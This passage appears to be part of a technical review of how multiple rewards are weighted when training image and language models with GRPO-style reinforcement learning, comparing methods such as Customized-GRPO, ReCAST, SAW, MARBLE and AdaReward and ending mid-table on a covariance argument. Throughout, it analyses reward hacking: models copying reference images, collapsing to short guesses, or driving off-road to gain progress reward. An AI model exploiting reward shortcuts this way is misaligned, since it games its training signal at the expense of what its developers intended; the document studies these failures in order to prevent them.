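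As a diffusion model removes noise, often over 15 to 50 steps, the layout emerges first and fine detail last. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the usual explanation that large-scale features vary more strongly than fine ones, so it takes more noise to hide them and they reappear sooner as it is removed. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compared the model's prediction of the finished image at each step with the final result. Coarse structure settled early, while the finest detail was complete only at the end.

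The reward usually comes after the last step. According to *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), GRPO for these models normally gives every step the finished image's reward, whatever that step contributed. Varying the weights by step still relies on the finished image's scores, but it changes how much each score counts in training each step.

### Identity against the prompt

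Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Synergy*, used such weights in their method, Customized-GRPO. Their model places a given subject in a new scene. A user might supply a photograph of a cat and ask for the same cat in a police outfit. One reward used DINOv2, a model that extracts visual features, to measure how closely the subject resembled the one in the photograph. The other reward was for following the prompt and used the human-preference score HPSv3.

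Huang and colleagues first trained UNO, an existing model for this task, on a fixed weighted sum of two advantages, A_id for identity and A_prompt for prompt following, each normalised within the group as in MO-GRPO. The table compares fixed weights with their two remedies, a conflict term and weights that change by generation step. CLIP-T, the text-match score, wasn't a training reward.

| Training | Identity (DINO) | Text match (CLIP-T) | HPSv3 |
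|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
| Fixed weights, identity : prompt = 1 : 1 | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| Fixed weights, 1 : 1.5 | 0.801 | 0.298 | 7.56 |
| Step weights only | 0.795 | 0.295 | 7.95 |
| Conflict term only | 0.811 | 0.278 | 7.23 |
| Both remedies | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |

With equal weights, the model preserved the subject much better but largely ignored the prompt. Reproducing the reference picture is an easy way to score well on identity, much as copying the input was for the image editor. Raising the prompt's weight to 1.5 prevented this but lost more than half of the gain in identity, and HPSv3 still ended below its starting value. The model ignored the prompt even though each reward was normalised separately, so a difference in the rewards' spread can't be the main cause.

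### The two remedies

The conflict term depends on whether an image's two advantages have the same sign:

S = tanh(A_id · A_prompt)

The function tanh keeps S between −1 and 1. If at least one advantage is positive, training adds αS to the weighted sum. If neither is, it subtracts αS. Images that do well on both rewards therefore gain, images that do badly on both lose, and images that do well on one at the other's expense also lose. These invented examples use equal weights of 0.5 and the value that Huang and colleagues chose for α, also 0.5:

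| Image | A_id | A_prompt | Weighted sum | With conflict term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Copies the reference | 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Bad at both | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.38 |

The copied picture loses nearly all of its advantage. Because the penalty cannot exceed α, a more extreme copy with advantages of 3 and −1 would still end up with +0.50. Unlike a gate, the term treats the two rewards alike, so neither has to take priority.

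The second remedy changes the weights over the denoising steps. If t counts down from T (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), the prompt's weight is

- 0.7 in the early phase, while t is above T_trans
- 0.3 + 0.4 · σ(λ(t − t_c)) in the transition, while t is between T_id and T_trans
- 0.3 in the late phase, once t is at or below T_id

and the weight on identity is 1 minus this. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with its midpoint at t_c, and λ sets how steep it is. (The published formula has 1 − σ in the transition, which would make the prompt's weight rise there if λ is positive. The version above follows the researchers' description.) The prompt gets most of the weight while the model settles the composition, and identity gets most of it while the model fills in details such as fur markings.

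### What each remedy contributed

Either remedy prevents most of the fall in HPSv3 that occurs with equal fixed weights. The better fixed ratio, 1 : 1.5, is a fairer comparison. Against that ratio, the step weights alone score higher on HPSv3 but slightly lower on identity and text match. Only the two remedies together beat it on all three measures.

The combination also scored higher than the untrained model on identity and HPSv3, but marginally lower on text match. HPSv3 could therefore have risen because the pictures were more attractive, not because they followed the prompt more closely. Human evaluators, however, preferred the trained model's pictures to the untrained model's by 50% to 22% for prompt following and by 54% to 21% for identity.

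The best evidence that timing matters comes from reversing the schedule, giving identity the larger weight early and the prompt the larger weight late. Without the conflict term, identity fell from 0.795 to 0.605 and HPSv3 from 7.95 to 5.65, both well below the untrained model's scores. Because both rewards fell, this looks more like a breakdown in training than a different trade-off, so the size of the drop may exaggerate how much timing matters in normal use.

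The conflict term also needs tuning. When Huang and colleagues doubled α to 1, identity rose to 0.858 and HPSv3 dropped to 6.73, a milder version of the original failure. This is odd because the term treats both rewards alike. Perhaps identity is easier to improve, so the model favors it when the penalty for conflict is high.

### Structure first, appearance later

Super-resolution, which turns a small or blurred picture into a sharp one, involves a similar conflict. The result should match the structure of the original and also look crisp, but a model can make a picture look crisp by inventing detail. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bird-SR*, trained on a loss that shifts from one aim to the other:

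L = λ · L_reward + (1 − λ) · L_structure, with λ = s^γ

Here s is the share of the denoising already done. L_reward compares the picture's score on CLIPIQA, a learned rating of image quality, with that of the true sharp picture, and L_structure measures how far the two pictures differ. A larger γ keeps the weight on structure for longer. (The published formula has t/T in place of s. Elsewhere in the paper t counts down, which would put the reward first, contrary to the description.)

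Fan and colleagues report that too little structural constraint in the early steps damaged structure and led to reward hacking. Their measurements provide little support for this. Halfway through denoising, the reward's weight is 0.93 when γ is 0.1 and 0.004 when γ is 8, yet between these settings a separate quality rating changed only from 67.22 to 67.26, and the structural error, LPIPS, from 0.328 to 0.322. Changing γ also changes the reward's overall weight, since the average of s^γ is 1/(γ + 1), or 0.91 and 0.11 for these two values, so even a larger difference in the results wouldn't have shown that timing was responsible.

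Removing all the constraints had a clearer effect. Training on the reward alone raised the structural error from the starting model's 0.331 to 0.355, while the full method lowered it to 0.322. On these test pictures, reward-only training also slightly lowered the CLIPIQA score, from 0.550 to 0.541, although reward hacking would lead us to expect a higher score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Inference-time Scaling with Adaptive Frequency Steering for Image Super-Resolution*, compared schedules without training anything. At each denoising step they generated ten candidates, kept the highest-scoring one and refined it. They repeated the whole process, using each round's result as the reference for the next. Their segmented schedule selected for similarity to the reference early, for both similarity and CLIPIQA in the middle, and for CLIPIQA alone at the end.

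| Selection rule | Pixel accuracy (PSNR, higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIPIQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 23.24 | 0.1976 | 0.7106 |
| Constant sum | 23.73 | 0.2043 | 0.7539 |
| Gradual change | 23.73 | 0.2042 | 0.7368 |
| Segmented | 24.13 | 0.2089 | 0.7312 |

The segmented schedule did worse than the constant sum on both scores used for selection, but better on pixel accuracy, which was not used for selection. This is consistent with the constant sum over-optimising the selection scores, but weaker optimisation under the segmented schedule would produce the same pattern. Selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't teach the model a shortcut, and the result is only indirect evidence about training.

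### Spending a fixed budget

In these designs, people decided which reward should come first. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, separate how much each reward counts from when it counts, and set the timing automatically. The user gives each reward i a budget λᵢ, with the budgets adding up to 1. A matrix W, with one row per reward and one column per denoising step, says how that budget is spent. Training at step t uses the reward

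rₜ = T · (W₁ₜr₁ + … + Wₘₜrₘ)

where T is the number of steps and m the number of rewards. W has to satisfy two constraints:

- Each row adds up to that reward's budget: Σₜ Wᵢₜ = λᵢ.
- Each column adds up to the same total: Σᵢ Wᵢₜ = 1/T.

An ordinary fixed sum is the special case in which every Wᵢₜ equals λᵢ/T.

To find out when each reward matters, Chen and colleagues take good pictures from a stronger generator, add noise up to a given step, and have their own model finish each picture 16 times. With little noise, the finished pictures keep most of their original quality. With more noise, the weaker model has to redo more of the work and the scores fall. The gain at step t is

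log(average score starting from step t − 1) − log(average score starting from step t)

A large gain means that the reward depends heavily on what happens at that step. Chen and colleagues rescale each reward's gains to average 1, which gives gᵢₜ, and set

Wᵢₜ = aᵢ · exp(gᵢₜ) · bₜ

They adjust the factors aᵢ and bₜ in turn until the rows and columns have the right totals. Suppose there are two steps and two rewards with equal budgets. The layout reward has gains of 1.5 and 0.5, and the detail reward has the reverse. The matrix is then:

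| | Early step | Late step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout reward | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| Detail reward | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both rewards had the same pattern of gains, the column constraint would force every entry back to 0.25, the ordinary fixed sum. So the method can help only to the extent that rewards matter at different times. One of the two experiments combined a reward for correctly spelled text in pictures with CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. All four gains peaked within two steps of each other in a 25-step process, which left limited room to shift the weights, although the spelling reward had a sharper peak than the others.

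The improvements were correspondingly modest. Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with five sets of budgets and three random seeds, which gave 15 matched comparisons in each experiment. The second experiment replaced the spelling reward with GenEval's check for the right objects. Both experiments used HPSv3 as an outside evaluator.

| Experiment | Measure | Untrained | Fixed sum | ReCAST | ReCAST ahead |
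|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Weighted training reward | 1.642 | 2.867 | 2.920 | 11 of 15 |
| | HPSv3 | 12.69 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 11 of 15 |
| Objects | Weighted training reward | 1.784 | 2.881 | 2.878 | 7 of 15 |
| | HPSv3 | 9.19 | 8.02 | 8.58 | 10 of 15 |

In the objects experiment, the fixed sum raised all four training rewards while HPSv3 fell, which suggests mild reward hacking that was not visible in any of the four. ReCAST recovered about half of the HPSv3 loss, but HPSv3 results varied widely between seeds, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Measuring the gains for 25 steps took about 90 GPU-hours, compared with 37 for one spelling run, although later runs can reuse the measurements.

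### Shortcuts that pay at every step

ReCAST's constraints make each reward's weights Wᵢₜ add up to λᵢ over all the steps. Suppose a shortcut changes reward i by Δᵢ in the finished picture. Training at step t favours the shortcut if Σᵢ WᵢₜΔᵢ is positive. Adding this quantity over all the steps gives Σᵢ λᵢΔᵢ, the shortcut's gain under the fixed sum. So if the fixed sum favours a shortcut, any rescheduling of a fixed budget leaves at least one step that favours it too. Rescheduling helps only when those steps can do little to produce the shortcut.

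A plausible reason the step weights helped in Customized-GRPO is that they discouraged copying the reference until the model had settled the composition. Suppose copying raises the identity advantage by 2 and lowers the prompt advantage by 1. With equal weights of 0.5, copying has a net advantage of 0.5 at every step. With the schedule, its net advantage is −0.1 in the early steps and 1.1 in the late steps. The average is still 0.5 if the two phases are equally long.

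This protection fails if copying gains more than 7/3 as much identity as it loses in prompt following, because the weighted reward then favours copying even in the early steps. A wider range of weights would raise this limit, but when Huang and colleagues replaced 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.9 and 0.1, HPSv3 fell from 8.32 to 7.27. They found that the model overfitted the reference picture when the prompt had so little weight in the last steps, so late steps can evidently still do damage.

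The conflict term instead reduces the reward for copying at every step. This difference may be why Customized-GRPO needed both remedies to beat the better fixed ratio. Neither remedy would help with a shortcut that harms something no reward measures, such as movement in edited video.

### When the useful steps change

ReCAST measures its gains once, before training. When Chen and colleagues measured them again on a trained model, the total gain across the four rewards had fallen to 3% of its original value, so the weights were based on a model that had since changed considerably.

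In *Timestep Weighting*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how the useful steps change, using a small image generator and one reward at a time. The best emphasis on the noisy early steps was greater for rewards for pictures that looked like cars than for a reward for matching edges. For three of the six rewards, moving the emphasis from noisy to cleaner steps during training beat the best fixed emphasis they tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that the useful steps depend on the gap between what the model currently produces and what the reward favours. However, the useful steps may often change slowly, since short trial runs were usually enough to find a fixed emphasis that matched or beat the standard choice over a full run.

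## Setting the weights from measurements during training

ReCAST's weights went out of date because it measured only once, before training. A rule can instead keep measuring and reset the weights every few steps. AMRP did this in the mathematics experiments, as did the two DRBO rules. Other rules measure how much each reward varies, the direction of its gradient, how far its average is from a target, or how fast it is improving. These measurements can lead to opposite weights on the same training run.

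### Spread relative to the mean

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, start from the fact that a model learns some criteria sooner than others, so a fixed sum keeps adding in leftover noise from the ones it has mastered. SAW measures each reward's coefficient of variation over the whole batch and weights the reward by its share of the total:

CVᵢ = σᵢ / μᵢ  and  wᵢ = CVᵢ / (CV₁ + … + CV_K)

Here μᵢ is the reward's mean and σᵢ its standard deviation. With GRPO the weights multiply the rewards, and with GDPO they multiply the normalised rewards.

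He and colleagues illustrate the problem with four outputs. The model has mastered one criterion and is just starting to learn another, on which only output A scores anything. These scores reproduce the GRPO advantages they give for A and B:

| Output | Mastered reward | New reward | GRPO advantage | Total after normalising each reward | GRPO advantage with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.32 | +1.73 |
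| B | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | +0.84 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Both the plain sum and per-reward normalisation rank B first because of noise in the mastered reward. The coefficient of variation is 0.022 for the mastered reward and 1.73 for the new one, so SAW gives the new reward 98.8% of the weight and ranks A first. This ranking is right only if A's 0.04 is real progress, because if it is a grader's mistake, SAW has given nearly all the weight to that mistake.

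In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with rewards for correctness and format. The table gives accuracy on a separate tool-calling benchmark:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3B | 34.57% | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

The gains range from about one percentage point to almost nothing. Each figure averages four evaluations of a model, which reduces noise from testing but not from variation between training runs. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 under GRPO, but the judge that scored the summaries also supplied the training rewards.

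Like AMRP's volatility gate, this measure gives the most weight to whichever pass-or-fail reward the model earns least often. But the weight can change abruptly. In a batch of 2,048 outputs, the size used for tool calling, a single pass gives a coefficient of about 45, compared with 1 for a reward that half the outputs earn. The rare reward would then get 98% of the weight. If no outputs pass, its spread and weight are both zero.

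The coefficient also depends on where a score's zero lies. The tool-calling correctness score can be negative, so He and colleagues shift it to start near zero before measuring. They acknowledge that there is no obvious shift to use for a learned reward model with no known minimum.

### Hypervolume and gradients

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two rules for adjusting the reward weights during training. They tested both mainly on Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

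The first rule uses hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the achieved ones dominate. With two rewards, each achieved outcome marks out a rectangle between itself and a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. Suppose earlier versions of a model scored (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), with the reference point at zero. They cover an area of 0.47. A new version that scores (0.7, 0.6) raises this to 0.51, a gain of 0.04. Lu and colleagues then multiply every reward in the next step by

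0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(gain in hypervolume)

which is 0.56 here, compared with 0.50 for a version that adds nothing.

This rule scales all the rewards equally, so the designers' fixed weights still set the balance between them. GRPO's normalisation should largely cancel the scaling. Under GRPO, average accuracy with the rule rose from 0.832 to 0.850 when accuracy had half the weight and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 when all three rewards had equal weights. If the scaling does cancel, differences of this size are due to chance.

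The second rule does change the balance. In the notation of the two-gradient example, it computes

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + g_K)

and multiplies each weight by exp(c · Iᵢ), where c sets the speed of change, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. A reward gains weight if its gradient is long or agrees with the others. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by looking for the weights that most improve the plain, unweighted sum at the next step, so it doesn't protect any one component.

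Reweighting makes the shortcut worse in the two-gradient example. With g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), I₁ is 12 and I₂ is −2. If c is 0.01, equal weights become 0.535 and 0.465, and r₂ falls by 1.2 per unit of step size instead of 1.0.

In the mathematics experiments, the weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost moved to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With GRPO, the trained model reached an accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens per answer, while three sets of fixed weights reached about the same accuracy with 831 to 861 tokens. But in the hypervolume experiments, fixed weights that emphasised conciseness and clarity did equally well, with an accuracy of 0.837 and 650 tokens. Those experiments used a constant learning rate and the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, so ordinary training settings evidently mattered as much as adapting the weights.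 Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on two other models, for which shortening the answers always reduced accuracy.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARBLE*, use gradients to look for a step that raises every reward. They shorten or lengthen each gradient to length 1, which gives ĝᵢ, and choose weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

|α₁ĝ₁ + … + α_Kĝ_K|²

The shortest such vector never points against any of the gradients, so a small enough step along it lowers no reward. In the two-gradient example, both α's are 0.5. Because g₁ is longer than g₂, this corresponds to a weight of 0.74 on the original g₂, which is inside the safe range of 2/3 to 0.8. When g₁ doubles, that weight rises to 0.85, which is inside the new safe range of 0.8 to 8/9.

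Computing every gradient separately is slow, however, so MARBLE does it only once every ten steps. On the other nine, it uses the α's as weights on the normalised rewards, without adjusting for the lengths of the gradients. With two rewards the α's are always equal, so these steps would use an ordinary equal sum, and in the example r₂ falls again. With more rewards the α's can differ, and a reward gets more weight if its gradient points away from the others. Two rewards with identical gradients share the weight that one would get, which avoids the double counting that remains after per-reward normalisation.

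Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards: GenEval, the accuracy of written text in the picture, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.

| Weights | GenEval | Written text | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.237 | 0.204 |
| Fixed at 0.2 each | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
| Recomputed at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |
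| MARBLE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.283 | 0.355 |

(The untrained scores are without guidance, a sampling technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. With it, the untrained model scores 0.63 on GenEval and 0.285 on CLIPScore.)

MARBLE's advantage over fixed weights is largest on the rewards for correct objects and written text, which only some prompts test. Zhao and colleagues also measured the update from a weighted sum and found that it worked against at least one reward in 80% of mini-batches. The run with fixed weights still finished above the unguided starting model on all five rewards, so the frequent conflicts in individual updates slowed improvement on some rewards without reversing it.

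### Targets and limits

Rules based on targets need only each reward's average. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to decide which of two answers is better. The model writes a discussion among several imagined evaluators before giving its verdict. They rewarded it for a correct verdict (target 0.95), a useful discussion (0.85), discussing only when that helped (0.85), and using the required format (0.99).

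Their rule, AdaReward, takes the gap δ between a reward's target and its current average and calculates

- w′ = w(1 + 0.5δ) if the average is below the target
- w′ = w(1 + 0.1δ) if the average is at or above it

Every five steps, it limits w′ to preset bounds and then sets the new weight to 0.3w + 0.7w′. If the verdict reward has a weight of 5 and an average of 0.75, its weight rises to 5.35.

Weights fall much more slowly than they rise. Even a perfect format score is only 0.01 above its target, and at that rate halving the format weight would take about 5,000 steps. The rule therefore mostly raises the weights of rewards that are below target. The verdict and discussion weights start at 5 and 2 and have upper bounds of 10 and 4, so if both rewards stayed below target for long enough, both weights would reach their bounds and return to their original ratio.

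Adaptive weights raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points on two benchmarks, under both GRPO and GDPO. With fixed weights, GRPO lowered accuracy on one of these benchmarks from 89.5% to 87.5%. The secondary rewards, for discussion and efficiency, were safer than most because they already depended partly on a correct verdict, much as they would with a gate.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, have designers set a limit on how often each kind of violation may occur. Each constraint k has a number z_k, which rises while its violation rate is above the limit and falls while it is below. The constraint's multiplier is its share of the exponentials:

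λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_R) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_R belongs to the main reward, whose own multiplier λ_R is whatever remains. If one constraint is far from its limit, it can take nearly all the weight.

Girgis and colleagues normalise each score separately, then apply the multipliers to the resulting advantages when combining them. If the multipliers applied to the raw scores, a score that varied more would have more influence than its multiplier suggests, as readability did in translation. They also show that changing any multiplier would then change the spread of the combined score, which strengthens or weakens every other term in that group. With normalised scores, a constraint with a multiplier of 0.9 has nine times the weight of a main reward with 0.1.

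They tested both versions on a driving benchmark, starting from a model trained on recorded driving. The main reward combined progress along the route with comfort and similar qualities. The constraints were to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction at least 99% of the time.

| Training | Progress | Stays on drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.836 | 0.789 | 0.651 |
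| Equal fixed weights on rewards | 0.968 | 0.625 | 0.445 |
| Equal fixed weights on advantages | 0.954 | 0.661 | 0.490 |
| 80% of fixed weight on drivable area, rewards | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.463 |
| 80% of fixed weight on drivable area, advantages | 0.890 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Constraints, rewards | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, advantages | 0.796 | 0.928 | 0.774 |

With every fixed weighted sum, the model learned to drive further and leave the drivable area more often, even when the reward for staying in that area had 80% of the weight. When rewards were combined with equal weights, the collision and direction scores also fell. The sum therefore probably went down on the test scenes, so the problem may be one term dominating the updates more than the model hacking the sum. Constraints reversed the damage, and combining advantages worked better than combining rewards in all three comparisons.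 Training directly on the overall score, a product that becomes zero after any serious violation, produced a score of only 0.612, probably because so many attempts scored zero.

In the earlier experiments on short guesses, the Lagrangian rule constrained brevity, and the models lost their accuracy. Girgis and colleagues did the opposite on primary-school mathematics problems, making brevity the main reward and correctness, format and valid integer answers the constraints. With a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 76.8% for GDPO and 73.1% when the constraints applied to rewards instead of advantages. The answers were also twice as long as GDPO's (257 tokens compared with 127). A fixed sum with more weight on correctness might have closed some of the accuracy gap.

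### Rubrics with many criteria

For open-ended writing, a judge model often scores each criterion in a rubric separately. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fully the current outputs satisfy each criterion, as a value P from 0 to 1 that counts the best-scoring outputs more heavily. It then multiplies each criterion's original weight by roughly (1 − P)² and rescales the weights to keep their total. The multiplier for a criterion at 0.5 is therefore about 25 times the multiplier for one at 0.9. The calculation is separate for each prompt and reuses the judge's existing scores, so it adds almost no computation.

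One version of Focal Reward started from equal weights and another from weights suggested by GPT-4o. The better of the two beat the best fixed rule on all six benchmarks with all three models, by an average of 1.38 to 2.50 points depending on the model. That consistency is stronger evidence for the method than the size of any one gain.

Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, favour criteria that are improving. They track a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each criterion, define its reliable gain as

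Q = change in (μ − 0.1σ)

and multiply its weight by exp(3Q) before rescaling. A criterion that stops improving has a Q near zero and keeps its weight until others improve. If Q covers the whole period between updates, the gains add up, so a criterion's weight reflects its total improvement since the start more than its recent speed.

SPARD also gives more weight to the kinds of prompts on which the favoured criteria vary most. With eight criteria, it raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 48.46 with equal weights to 50.03 on one model, and from 62.17 to 63.69 on another. Much of this gain came from weighting the prompts. When Zhi and colleagues tested each part on five benchmarks, removing the adaptive reward weights lowered the average by 0.8 and 0.3 points on the two models, while removing the prompt weights lowered it by 1.4 and 1.5.

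### Opposite weights from the same scores

The mathematics run that collapsed within five steps shows how far these rules can disagree. The values in the table are calculated rather than taken from training. They come from applying four of the formulas to the change between steps 35 and 40, when accuracy fell to 0.090 and format and length rose to about 0.94. The calculations treat every score as pass or fail. For the last two rules, they start from equal weights and make one update, with a target of 0.95 for each reward.

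| Rule | Measurement | Share of weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | None | 33% |
| Focal Reward | Room for improvement | 99% |
| SAW | Spread relative to mean | 86% |
| AdaReward | Distance from target | 39%, and rising |
| SPARD | Recent improvement | 10% |

SPARD gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved. It would have reinforced the shortcut, because format and length were improving quickly while accuracy was getting worse. DRBO's delta rule also favours recent improvement, and in the experiments it left accuracy almost ten points below AMRP's.

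Extra weight on a lagging reward is useful only if the model can still improve it, and recent improvement is the most direct evidence that it can. But a reward can also improve rapidly because the model has found a shortcut, and a neglected criterion may have stopped improving because another reward is holding it back.

Rewards also do not always level off in the same order. In JudgePanel, format levelled off after about 50 steps while the verdicts kept improving. In SAW's tool-calling task, correctness levelled off first, at around step 25 to 30, and the format score stayed near zero until then. During those early steps, SAW would have given more weight to format, and SPARD would have given more to correctness. The model learned the format sooner with SAW, and its correctness was about the same, so moving weight away from correctness, the more important reward, did no visible harm there.

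SAW and the target-based rules can also disagree when scores aren't pass or fail. If every output scores close to 0.2 on correctness, the reward is far from any sensible target but has little spread, so AdaReward would raise its weight and SAW would lower it. SAW treats low spread as a sign that the model has learned the criterion, but the model may instead be stuck at a low score.

### Low scores that more weight cannot fix

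A reward can stay low because no output can earn it, because its scores are mostly random, or because the grader marks good outputs down. The formulas imply the following:

| Rule | Impossible | Noisy | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | No weight | More weight | More weight if the scores vary |
| Lu and colleagues' gradient rule | Loses weight as others gain | More weight, because noise lengthens the measured gradient | Less weight if it opposes the other rewards |
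| MARBLE | Almost no weight | Usually at least an equal share | More weight if it opposes the other rewards |
| AdaReward, Constrained GRPO, Focal Reward | More weight | More weight | More weight |
| SPARD | Loses weight as others improve | Little lasting gain | More weight once the model learns to exploit it |

An impossible reward does less harm than readers may infer from the table, because it gives every output the same score and so has no effect on the update. But in Constrained GRPO, a limit that the model can't meet keeps taking weight from the main reward, which shrinks the useful part of each update.

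The difficulty in MARBLE is distinguishing rewards that are impossible to earn from those that are only hard to earn. Zhao and colleagues found that a batch with no successful images could push a reward's weight close to zero, where it stayed for the next ten steps. They now use a weighted average of the old weights (70%) and the new ones (30%).

Noise is more harmful because it produces reward differences that training can reinforce. A random reward's gradient is usually at right angles to the others, and MARBLE rescales it to the same length as the rest. With four other rewards that don't conflict, the random reward would get between a fifth and a half of the weight. SPARD's penalty for spread offers little protection because it applies only when the spread increases.

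Adaptive weights work worst when a reward is wrong. A target-based rule raises that reward's weight until outputs start to score well enough on the faulty grader. MARBLE looks for steps that lower no reward, which in effect rules out improvements that the faulty reward scores badly. Zhi and colleagues warn that dynamic weighting can amplify the biases of judge models, and recommend checking for those biases before anyone uses the trained model.

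### The cost of adapting

The extra computation depends on whether a rule needs gradients. In tests by He and colleagues, SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while Lu and colleagues' gradient rule added between 159% and 189%. MARBLE ran at 56% of the usual speed when it computed all the gradients at every step, and at 97% when it computed them every tenth step.

Changing the weights also makes training harder to follow. Under SAW, an answer in the collapsed mathematics run that was correct but long and untidy would earn 0.51 at step 35 and 0.86 at step 40. A rising total could therefore come from the weights alone, so developers have to watch each component separately. Frequent changes can also hurt the model. MARBLE did worse on all five rewards when it recomputed its weights at every step, and Zhao and colleagues got their best results by returning to equal weights for a short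 period at the end.

None of these measurements can show which criterion matters most. He et al. let users multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, and Girgis et al. put the priorities into the limits. JudgePanel keeps the verdict's weight between 3 and 10 and the other weights between 1 and 4. These bounds usually keep the verdict's weight the highest, but they allow a weight of 3 on a correct verdict and 4 on correct formatting.

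## When a fixed sum fails: what the cases share and where they differ

Rules such as SAW and SPARD can choose opposite weights because each relies on an indirect sign of which reward needs more weight. A more direct sign is a reward's covariance with the weighted sum, which is positive when outputs that score well on that reward also tend to have high totals. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that a small enough training step raises a reward if this covariance is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative. The proof depends on assumptions that language models don't fully meet, and the failure of one of them probably explains why correctness can collapse even when its covariance is positive.

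### The covariance law

Let s(y) be the weighted sum for output y. Lu and Jiang consider an update that raises the average of s but pays a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best new policy multiplies the probability of each output by exp(ηs(y)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To first order, the expected value of reward i then changes by

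η × Cov(rᵢ, s), averaged over prompts

With two rewards, the covariance for the second is

Cov(r₂, s) = w₂σ₂² + w₁ρσ₁σ₂

where the σ's are standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the rewards. The first term is the reward's effect on itself, which is never negative. The second is the other reward's effect on it. The condition for two gradients has the same form, but developers can check this one from the scores alone.

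Suppose both weights are 1 and the correlation is −0.5:

| Standard deviations | Cov(r₁, s) | Cov(r₂, s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.090 − 0.015 = +0.075 | 0.010 − 0.015 = −0.005 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.010 − 0.005 = +0.005 | 0.010 − 0.005 = +0.005 |

The second reward falls when the spreads are unequal but rises when they are equal, although the rewards conflict just as much in both cases. With unequal spreads, both rewards would also rise if the second had between 1.5 and 6 times the weight of the first.

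Two normalised rewards with equal weights have equal spreads, so both should improve unless they are perfectly opposed. With three equally weighted normalised rewards, one can get worse even without perfect opposition. If the first two correlate at 0.9 with each other and at −0.6 with the third, the third has a covariance of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 with the sum, while each of the others has 1 + 0.9 − 0.6 = +1.3. The third should therefore fall, because the first two largely measure the same thing and the sum counts it twice. Doubling the third reward's weight would let all three rise, with covariances of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8.

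The law assumes bounded rewards, a small step and a fixed score for each output. It also assumes that training can change the probability of each output separately. Lu and Jiang extend the result to GRPO by replacing s with the advantage. This extension holds if GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy removes only a small part of the update. The covariance depends on what the model currently produces, so its sign can change during training.

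### Why normalised rewards can still collapse

When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness and brevity using MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward, the models' answers shrank to nine-token guesses. Their adaptation of Ba and colleagues' Pareto-front method to language models had the same result. According to the covariance law, answers shouldn't shrink like this with MO-GRPO.

Nor should it happen with a plain sum of two pass-or-fail rewards. If a share c of answers is correct, a share b is short and a share j is both, then with equal weights

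Cov(correctness, s) = j + c(1 − b − c)

This covariance can't be negative. When b + c is at most 1, neither term is negative. When b + c is above 1, one term is negative, but the two groups of answers must overlap by at least b + c − 1, which is enough to offset it. The same argument applies to every group of answers that GRPO samples, so no one could have foreseen the collapse by measuring the covariance.

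The most likely explanation is the assumption that training can change each output's probability separately. Suppose a model guesses half the time and makes a serious attempt the other half. A guess is always short and wrong. An attempt is always long and has a 50% chance of being correct. In a large group, normalising each reward gives these totals:

| Output | Share | Correct | Short | Total |
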